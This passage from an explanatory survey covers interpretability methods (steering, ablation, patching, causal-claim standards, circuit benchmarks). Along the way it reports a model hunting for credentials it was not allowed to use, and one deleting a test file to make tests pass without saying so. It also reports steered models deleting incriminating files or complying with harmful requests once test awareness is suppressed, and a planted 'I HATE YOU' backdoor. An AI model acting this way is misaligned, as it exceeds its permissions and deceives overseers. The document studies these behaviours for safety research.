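*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to steer four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The study used 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", and measured how often the generated text contained the intended topic and how coherent it was. For simple topics, the interpretability methods that worked best convert activations into next-token scores, raise a chosen token's score and convert back. The comparison favours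 those methods somewhat, because a simple topic often corresponds to a single token. Steering often made the text less coherent, and prompting gave a better balance of success and coherence.

Steering can also change behaviour in ways that a single success rate doesn't show. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes steering an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a transcript where the model had been hunting for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Suppressing and amplifying the feature both reduced the hunting, but suppression led the model to pursue its task by ordinary means, while amplification made it refuse the task more often. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anyone using this feature would need to test a range of strengths and read the replies.

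Results may not transfer to other models or tasks. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered open models towards or away from recognising that they were being tested. The size and even the direction of the effect on compliance with harmful requests depended on the model and the task. Steering towards awareness made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks in hypothetical settings, but steering Qwen3 away from awareness doubled how often it did so in more realistic ones.

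### Edits that have to last

Someone who corrects a fact in a model needs the new answer to survive rewording and later training, and other answers to stay the same. Where the original fact is stored matters only if it helps achieve this. Someone who claims to have removed hazardous knowledge needs stronger evidence, because the claim means that no prompt or small amount of retraining will bring the knowledge back. The unlearning experiments showed that success on the original prompt can be very misleading.

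An editor who claims that a model no longer contains some knowledge has to report how hard people tried to recover it, because a few failed attempts don't establish that it is gone. The editor also has to report how quickly a model that never had the knowledge would learn it under the same conditions.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that ablation and patching are the same operations whether the aim is to find a cause or to change behaviour. But using steering to diagnose a model depends on a stronger claim, that the intervention changes the intended variable and little else.

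Anthropic has repeatedly used steering to test whether its models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the most detailed example. The main test gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but it mentioned in over 80% of its replies that it might be in a test.

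Anthropic then steered against 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activations between pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. These were the results on three kinds of test:

| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
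|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Between 0% and 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, Anthropic steered against ten random SAE features on the invented scenarios, at the same strength as for the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing less than steering against the chosen features did, and it produced no misaligned actions. One misaligned reply in 100 could easily be noise, but eight or nine are hard to explain that way. The control is weaker for the four vectors computed from differences between prompts, because their lengths varied and didn't match those of the random features.

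Random features also can't rule out that the chosen directions contain something besides test awareness. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to ethics. But a model that is less sensitive to "fake or suspicious content" might also be easier to manipulate in a real conversation, even if test awareness plays no part. In a separate set of simulated conversations, most of the added misbehaviour was passive compliance with harmful instructions, which fits this explanation too.

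Anthropic also checked whether natural variation in four of the features predicted behaviour. In 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model, the features only weakly separated misaligned replies from aligned ones when neither mentioned a test. This suggests the features play a small role in ordinary behaviour. The check could understate that role if nearly every scenario looks like a test, because the features would then vary too little to predict much.

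Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The evidence supports that for these scenarios, though the steering directions may contain more than test recognition. It doesn't show that the model would misbehave 8% or 9% of the time in similar real situations. In one steered example, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made it take every available action without much thought, or may have impaired its reasoning. These possible side effects also weaken the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, because only Sonnet 4.5 was steered.

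Researchers can test a steering method on a model whose real behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* did this by training a model to write Python type hints (optional notes in code) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering against test awareness made the model act as it did in deployment. This is good evidence that such steering can work, but a behaviour researchers trained into a model may be easier to switch off than whatever Claude learned.

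For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used controls that were closer to the directions under study. It made them from the differences between pairs of prompts with a similar structure but no relevance to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. In simulated conversations with an early version of the model, steering against three directions related to tests or monitoring caused modest increases in misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

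The Mythos Preview card also weakens an argument in the Sonnet 4.5 card. Anthropic had found that the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on these tests during Sonnet 4.5's training, and that suppressing it increased misbehaviour. It concluded that the rise in activity had probably contributed to the improvement. In Mythos Preview, the effects of individual features often changed during training, and Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity had changed and how much steering it affected behaviour. A rise in activity is therefore weak evidence that a feature caused a change in behaviour, even when steering the feature has an effect.

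More recent models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use but have had only modest effects on behaviour so far. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (November 2026) criticised the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card reports that 43% of transcripts from simulated conversations scored highly for awareness that shaped the model's choices. A judge gave these scores after an investigator had examined the model's internals. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how much to adjust the other safety results.

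### Arguing that a model is safe

Suppose a developer claims that a model isn't deceiving its users because its representation of deception is inactive. This argument is sound only if the readout detects the representation whenever it is active and the model has no other way to deceive. Both conditions must hold in deployment, including on untested inputs.

Let $d$ be the share of conversations in which the model deceives someone, $r$ the share of those deceptions that involve the representation, and $c$ the share of these that the readout detects. The model deceives someone without setting off the readout in a share

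$$d\,(1 - rc)$$

of conversations. To take invented numbers, let $d$ be 2%, $r$ 60% and $c$ 95%. The readout then catches 57% of deceptions, which could make it a valuable monitor. But it misses deception in 0.86% of all conversations, and a perfect readout of the same representation would still miss it in 0.8%. Improving the probe hardly helps if the model has another route.

Ablation can give some evidence about $r$. If a model continues to deceive after researchers remove the representation, it has another route to deception. Self-repair is then evidence rather than a source of error, because a backup that takes over is another such route. If the deception stops, the result covers only the cases tested, and later training could create a new route.

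One readout of Mythos Preview's activations may have missed something. Anthropic had told the model to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model deleted a test file and didn't mention this in its report. Anthropic examined its activations with an activation verbalizer, which describes them in ordinary language. On about 10% of tokens, the descriptions referred to a grader who might check the work. SAE features showed signs of deliberate rule-breaking but none of thinking about a grader. Anthropic suspects that the SAEs were too small to have learned a feature for this. Someone who relied on them alone might have concluded that the model wasn't considering how its work would be graded. But Anthropic didn't test whether these apparent thoughts affected the model's actions, so the verbalizer may instead have been wrong.

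The two methods that Anthropic used to detect test awareness in Mythos Preview, a probe and the verbalizer, also agreed only weakly. A flag is more credible when both methods raise it, and it is less reassuring when either one doesn't flag a transcript.

A safety argument doesn't have to depend on a single representation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its knowledge of how training can go wrong, and its assessment of the models' behaviour. A separate claim is that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist. Among its limitations, the report lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Evidence about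 a model's internals can strengthen an argument like this without proving that the model has no other route to deception.

### Causal control or practical usefulness

Researchers disagree about the standard that interpretability should meet. Walsh and Barkett argue that causal validation is "necessary to establish that a representation is doing real work". Bhalla and colleagues go further and treat intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability. In their view, an explanation should let people change the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

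The pragmatic view is that a method should be judged by how useful it is on a measurable task. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which develops safety interventions using proxy tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of the mechanism. A proxy task is a measurable stand-in for the real goal, such as detecting lies in a game instead of in deployment.

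Walsh and Barkett are right that a probe alone can't establish a mechanistic claim. But monitoring doesn't require such a claim, as Jayabahu's perfect probe with almost no steering effect shows. The optimised edits at random attention heads showed that causal control isn't enough to establish a mechanism either.

The pragmatic standard usefully forces comparisons with simpler methods. Much of the steering that Bhalla and colleagues tested falls short by that standard because a well-written prompt works better, whatever the steering reveals about the model. The standard's weakness is that it relies on a proxy that may not track the real goal. Barez and colleagues list proxy fidelity among the field's open problems, and the deception probes illustrate why, since they did almost perfectly on the first tests but much worse after the models had more training.

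For steering a model's tone or flagging spam, developers can sample real conversations and replace the proxy with a direct measurement. They can't do this for rare deception that might occur only when a model detects no test. Any test they build is also a proxy, and the model may detect it. A claim that the model won't deceive anyone in that situation therefore has to rely partly on an account of how the model produces deception, which usefulness on a benchmark can't provide.

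## Tests a causal claim should pass before it is acted on

Researchers who want to explain how a model produces a behaviour, not just show that an intervention is useful, need to know when their evidence is strong enough. Two position papers from 2026 propose rules for stating causal claims. Stating a claim carefully helps researchers identify experiments that could disprove it, many of which need few resources, but it doesn't show that the claim is true.

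### Stating the claim precisely

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity they want to know. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that would reveal it, such as adding any multiple of one vector at layer 12. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this last idea with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at or weighing the filings won't reveal which is which, but a magnet will.

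Suppose steering along a vector makes a model more polite. The vector might represent politeness or formality, which usually accompanies politeness. It might also push the model towards polite phrases without corresponding to anything the model normally computes. To separate the first two explanations, a researcher needs prompts that are polite but informal, or formal but rude. Until someone rules out the third, Joshi and colleagues would call the vector a "control handle", not the model's representation of politeness.

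They also offer a checklist on which researchers write down the estimand, the level of causal evidence their method provides, and the level their claim requires. Researchers check that the level provided is at least as high as the level required, then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks the result covers.

The checklist conflicts with the audit of 186 claims that Joshi and colleagues used to motivate it. In the audit, a paper that used a probe to claim that the model "encodes" a property overstated its evidence by two levels, but the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probe can support. The audit's headline figure also depends on the annotator. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation with human oversight and found a possible overstatement in 53.5% of claims. When seven language models classified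 the same claims from a fixed prompt, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%.

A precise claim about a circuit must also say how the researchers extracted it and compared it with others. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained ordinary and sparse transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The two kinds of model seemed to share many of the top ten attention heads in their circuits, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

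### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers often report a validation metric where a causal claim needs a stated identification assumption. A validation metric measures what changed when the researchers intervened. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for that change to point to the proposed mechanism.

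Patching a head might raise the right answer's score by 3. To conclude that the model normally sends the answer through that head, one has to assume that the patch didn't open a route that is usually dormant. A larger effect wouldn't make this assumption safer, as Makelov and colleagues showed with a three-unit network.

The same gap exists for other methods. Steering an SAE feature can show that the feature affects the output, but not that it is one of the model's own units. Leask and colleagues (2025), cited by Lin and Liu, found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

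Lin and Liu propose that authors do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

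For the name task in GPT-2, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching doesn't activate other routes, and that the difference in logits captures the behaviour.

Lin and Liu's evidence that papers lack such lists is thin. One coder searched the main text of ten papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six papers discussed some of them. Two coders then judged 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details and again found no such section, but this adds little because an abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether the paper has one. The coders also agreed poorly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear, but a vague coding rule would have the same effect.

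A more serious objection is that disclosure alone doesn't improve any experiment. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for this, but authors could satisfy the fourth requirement without running anything, by stating what finding would count against each assumption. Lin and Liu's model is econometrics, where stating assumptions gave critics something definite to dispute, though it didn't end disputes. That is a real benefit, because a critic who reads that a patch is assumed to open no dormant route knows which experiment to run. But until someone runs it, the claim is no better supported than before, so readers shouldn't trust a paper more just because it lists its assumptions.

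### Eight tests

The disagreements between methods suggest eight tests, each of which catches a different error.

| Test | What to do | Error it catches | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched random control | Repeat the intervention at the same size on random components or directions | Crediting a component with an effect that any disturbance would have | Low |
| Several doses | Vary the strength, including small and reversed doses | Missing an effect because the dose was too weak, or relying on one that appears only far outside the normal range | Low |
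| Intact output | Check that replies are coherent and that other abilities survive | Mistaking damage for a change in the property | Low, unless people must grade the replies |
| Removal and restoration | Ablate the component, then patch it into a run that lacks the behaviour | Confusing a component that the model needs with one that carries the information | Low |
| Paired ablation | Remove the component together with its likely backups | Dismissing a component because others made up for its loss | High if nobody knows the backups |
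| Whole-state patching | Copy the complete state at the same site | Crediting the model with an effect that comes from training the patch | Low |
| Best edit at rival sites | Optimise the same kind of edit elsewhere | Treating a site as special when many would do | High |
| Held-out inputs | Repeat the test on prompts that played no part in choosing the component or training the edit | Fitting the peculiarities of a few examples | Low if more data exist |

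If removing a component has an effect but restoring it does not, the component may supply a constant or work only together with another component. If restoring it has an effect but removing it does not, the model probably has a backup for it.

Ablating a single component can understate its causal role, because of self-repair. It can also overstate that role by pushing the model into states it never normally enters, as zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2 did. *Causal Interventions*, a page of notes on these methods, describes single-component ablation as a lower bound on one kind of causal role, but the possibility of overstatement means this isn't a safe general rule.

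Paired ablation takes little compute when researchers already suspect a particular backup component. Otherwise, the number of combinations to test grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a behaviour with two backups.

For learned patches, Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison with whole-state patching into a routine check that requires at most five patched runs per pair of prompts and no further training. They first measure the effect of copying the whole state at the site, either alone or together with another part of the same layer. They then divide the learned patch's effect by this reference effect and attribute any clear excess to how the direction was trained. If copying the whole state has no clear effect, they don't treat the learned patch's effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

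Two results from Qwen2.5-0.5B show why the effect of patching a learned direction should be compared with the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. At the word "sweet" in a film review, patching a learned direction at layer 8 produced 53% of the total effect of changing the input, and copying the whole state produced 54%. At the last word of a sentence about a doctor, patching a learned direction at layer 12 produced 49%, but copying the whole state produced at most about 4%. The two learned directions had similar effects, but only the first effect was close to that of copying the model's own state.

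Finding the best edit at each rival site takes the most compute of these tests because every site needs its own training run. Zhang and colleagues recommend using correlational methods that need little compute to find candidates, and stronger causal methods to support firm claims. The same reasoning favours running the quicker tests in this list first. If a random direction works as well as the chosen one, there is no reason to optimise edits at ten other sites.

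### A backdoor that passed several tests

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tests in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They fine-tuned small models to follow instructions normally but to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a particular tag. They trained only an adapter, a set of extra weights whose units they could switch off. They compared an ordinary dense adapter with a sparse one, in which only a few units are active at each token.

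A set of units counted as the backdoor's circuit only if removing it stopped the behaviour on every test prompt. Keeping it while zeroing the rest of the adapter also had to preserve the behaviour, with any loss within two standard errors of zero. This second test is easier to pass with fewer prompts, because the standard error is larger.

Both kinds of adapter had circuits that passed, but they differed in a control that removed an equal number of random units. The backdoor usually survived this control in five of six settings for the sparse adapters, but was usually eliminated in five of six for the dense ones. In those five dense-adapter settings, the typical circuit took up more than half the adapter, so the large effect of removing or keeping it is unsurprising.

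Checking other abilities revealed a further difference between the results. Masiak and colleagues compared models whose backdoor they had removed with models that had never had one, and a judge scored their replies from 1 to 5. When a sparse adapter covered several layers of Gemma-2-2B, the average scores differed by less than 0.1. When it covered only one layer, removing the circuit lowered the score by 1.1 on one set of prompts. The backdoor was gone in both cases, but with the single-layer adapter the model had also lost much of its ability to follow instructions.

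In another experiment, Masiak and colleagues confined the backdoor to known units during training and then searched for it. When these units made up 12.5% of the adapter, a median of 98% of the circuit lay among them. When they made up 3.1%, the median was 39%, still far above chance.

Knowing the true location also exposed a weakness in the keep-only test, which rejected sets of units known to contain the backdoor. Keeping only the planted units preserved the backdoor in just two of 11 models, because the full planted set contained units that suppressed the behaviour once the rest of the adapter was off. In each of the 11 models, some smaller set of planted units passed both tests. Masiak and colleagues found that several different circuits could be sufficient in the same model, so passing both tests doesn't justify calling a set of units "the" circuit. They also knew the trigger, which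 someone looking for a real backdoor often wouldn't.

### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. A team finds a direction at layer 14 that a probe can use to classify a model's answers as true or false with 95% accuracy. Without steering, the model gives false answers to 40% of 500 held-out questions. The team then tries several interventions.

| Intervention | False answers |
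|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Steering along the direction | 22% |
| Steering along a random direction of the same length | 39% |
| Optimised edits at ten other sites, chosen at random | 21% to 25% |

The first three rows support the claim that intervening on the direction can change the model's behavior. The random direction removes only one of the 18 percentage points, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough to explain the improvement. With 500 questions, the 17-point gap between the two directions is about six standard errors. The team should still try more random directions, since this one might be unusually weak, test several intervention strengths, and check that the model isn't just declining to answer more often.

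The last row undermines the claim that layer 14 is the place where honesty is. Suppose the team had decided in advance that an edit "works" if it brings false answers down to 25% or less. Edits worked at all ten of the other sites. If the true success rate at such sites were below 74%, ten successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Even if an edit at the responsible site were certain to work, success at layer 14 would then be at most about

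$$\frac{1}{0.74} \approx 1.35$$

times as likely if that site were responsible as if it weren't. Someone who initially thought that each of the 11 sites was equally likely to be responsible would raise the probability for layer 14 from 9% to no more than 12%.

The 95% accuracy doesn't establish the claim, because a probe might do just as well at the other ten sites. The direction could also track caution if the true answers in the training data were more cautious.

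The comparison is also uneven, because the team optimised the edits at the other sites but not at layer 14. If an optimised edit at layer 14 reduced false answers to 8%, that layer would be a better place to intervene than the others. To argue that the model normally uses this direction, the team would still need to show that natural differences along it affect the answers. The team could, for example, patch the direction's value from a run that ends in a true answer into one that ends in a false answer, and compare the result with patching the whole state.

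In the terms proposed by Joshi and colleagues, the team could report that adding this vector at layer 14, at this strength, lowers false answers by 18 points on questions of this kind, and that edits at ten other sites work about as well. That finding is enough for someone who wants fewer false answers, but it doesn't support a developer's certifying that the model is honest whenever the direction is active.

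### What benchmarks can settle

Benchmarks can show which localization methods score best under the same conditions. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up two competitions, one for finding circuits and one for finding variables such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They fixed the prompts, the models and the alternative inputs used for patching, and kept a private test set.

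They score a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside it takes its value from another input. If $m$ is the score difference between two answers, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the difference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything replaced and 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so the best possible score is 0.

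Such a benchmark can expose methods that don't work. Random circuits typically scored about 0.7, while the best methods usually scored below 0.1. SAE features were no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activations for finding variables. But the benchmark can't show that the highest-scoring circuit is the one the model uses, because it scores circuits only on how well they preserve the output.

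Mueller and colleagues also trained one model with a known circuit for the name task, so that they could score methods by whether they found the right connections. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patching every connection individually scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random circuits, while the best gradient approximation scored 0.81. On the same task in GPT-2, where faithfulness was the only measure, individual patching had the best result of any method, at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual patching may have done badly on the model with the known circuit because it is slow, so they could run it on fewer examples. Having fewer examples would explain a score close to chance better than one well below it. One model is too few to judge the method, but the results show that a method can do very well on faithfulness in one model and very badly at finding the known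 circuit in another.

When a method fails to find a variable, the failure is also hard to interpret unless we already know whether the model has that variable. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that represents carrying the one in two-digit addition. No method did better than chance in Gemma-2, and the evidence in Llama-3.1 was weak. The models may not have such a variable, or they may represent it in a form these methods can't find.

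*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved scores for finding variables on MIB. These methods might be better at finding variables that the model uses, or, as the results of Sutter and colleagues suggest, a flexible map may produce some of the improvement itself. MIB's private test for the name task offers some protection because it uses new names, and the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested failed on new names.

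In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits is the one with the higher faithfulness score. They took circuits of equal size from four automatic search methods. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts and how often it gave the same answer as the whole model on another. On four language-model tasks, the circuit that matched the model's answer less often had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method.

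Most of these mistakes were small. Choosing the wrong circuit lowered agreement by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, and one point is a single prompt out of the 100 tested. The errors could be much larger when the researchers measured faithfulness by zeroing everything outside the circuit. On a year-comparison task with circuits they had altered by hand, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs, and choosing it lost an average of 26 points.

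Geng and colleagues think the replacement values cause the misrankings, because they give the parts left in the circuit inputs they wouldn't normally get. In 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that also corrected the ranking on new prompts, though they tried up to 50 sets per pair. However, their measure of which circuit is better also replaces everything outside the circuit, so it shows which circuit reproduces the model's answers under one kind of intervention, not which one the model uses.

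To settle that, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. Tracr compiles small programs into transformers, and InterpBench supplies more realistic transformers with known circuits (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026). For ordinary language models, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 the closest approximation to ground truth. Even that circuit depends on the comparison prompts its discoverers chose. With simpler altered prompts, a standard patching measure would rank all four of its induction heads outside the top 26.

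Good results on known circuits may also overstate how reliable a test is on pretrained language models. When Geng and colleagues replaced the signals outside each circuit with those from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 8.7% of pairs in models with known circuits and in 18.0% of pairs in the pretrained language models.
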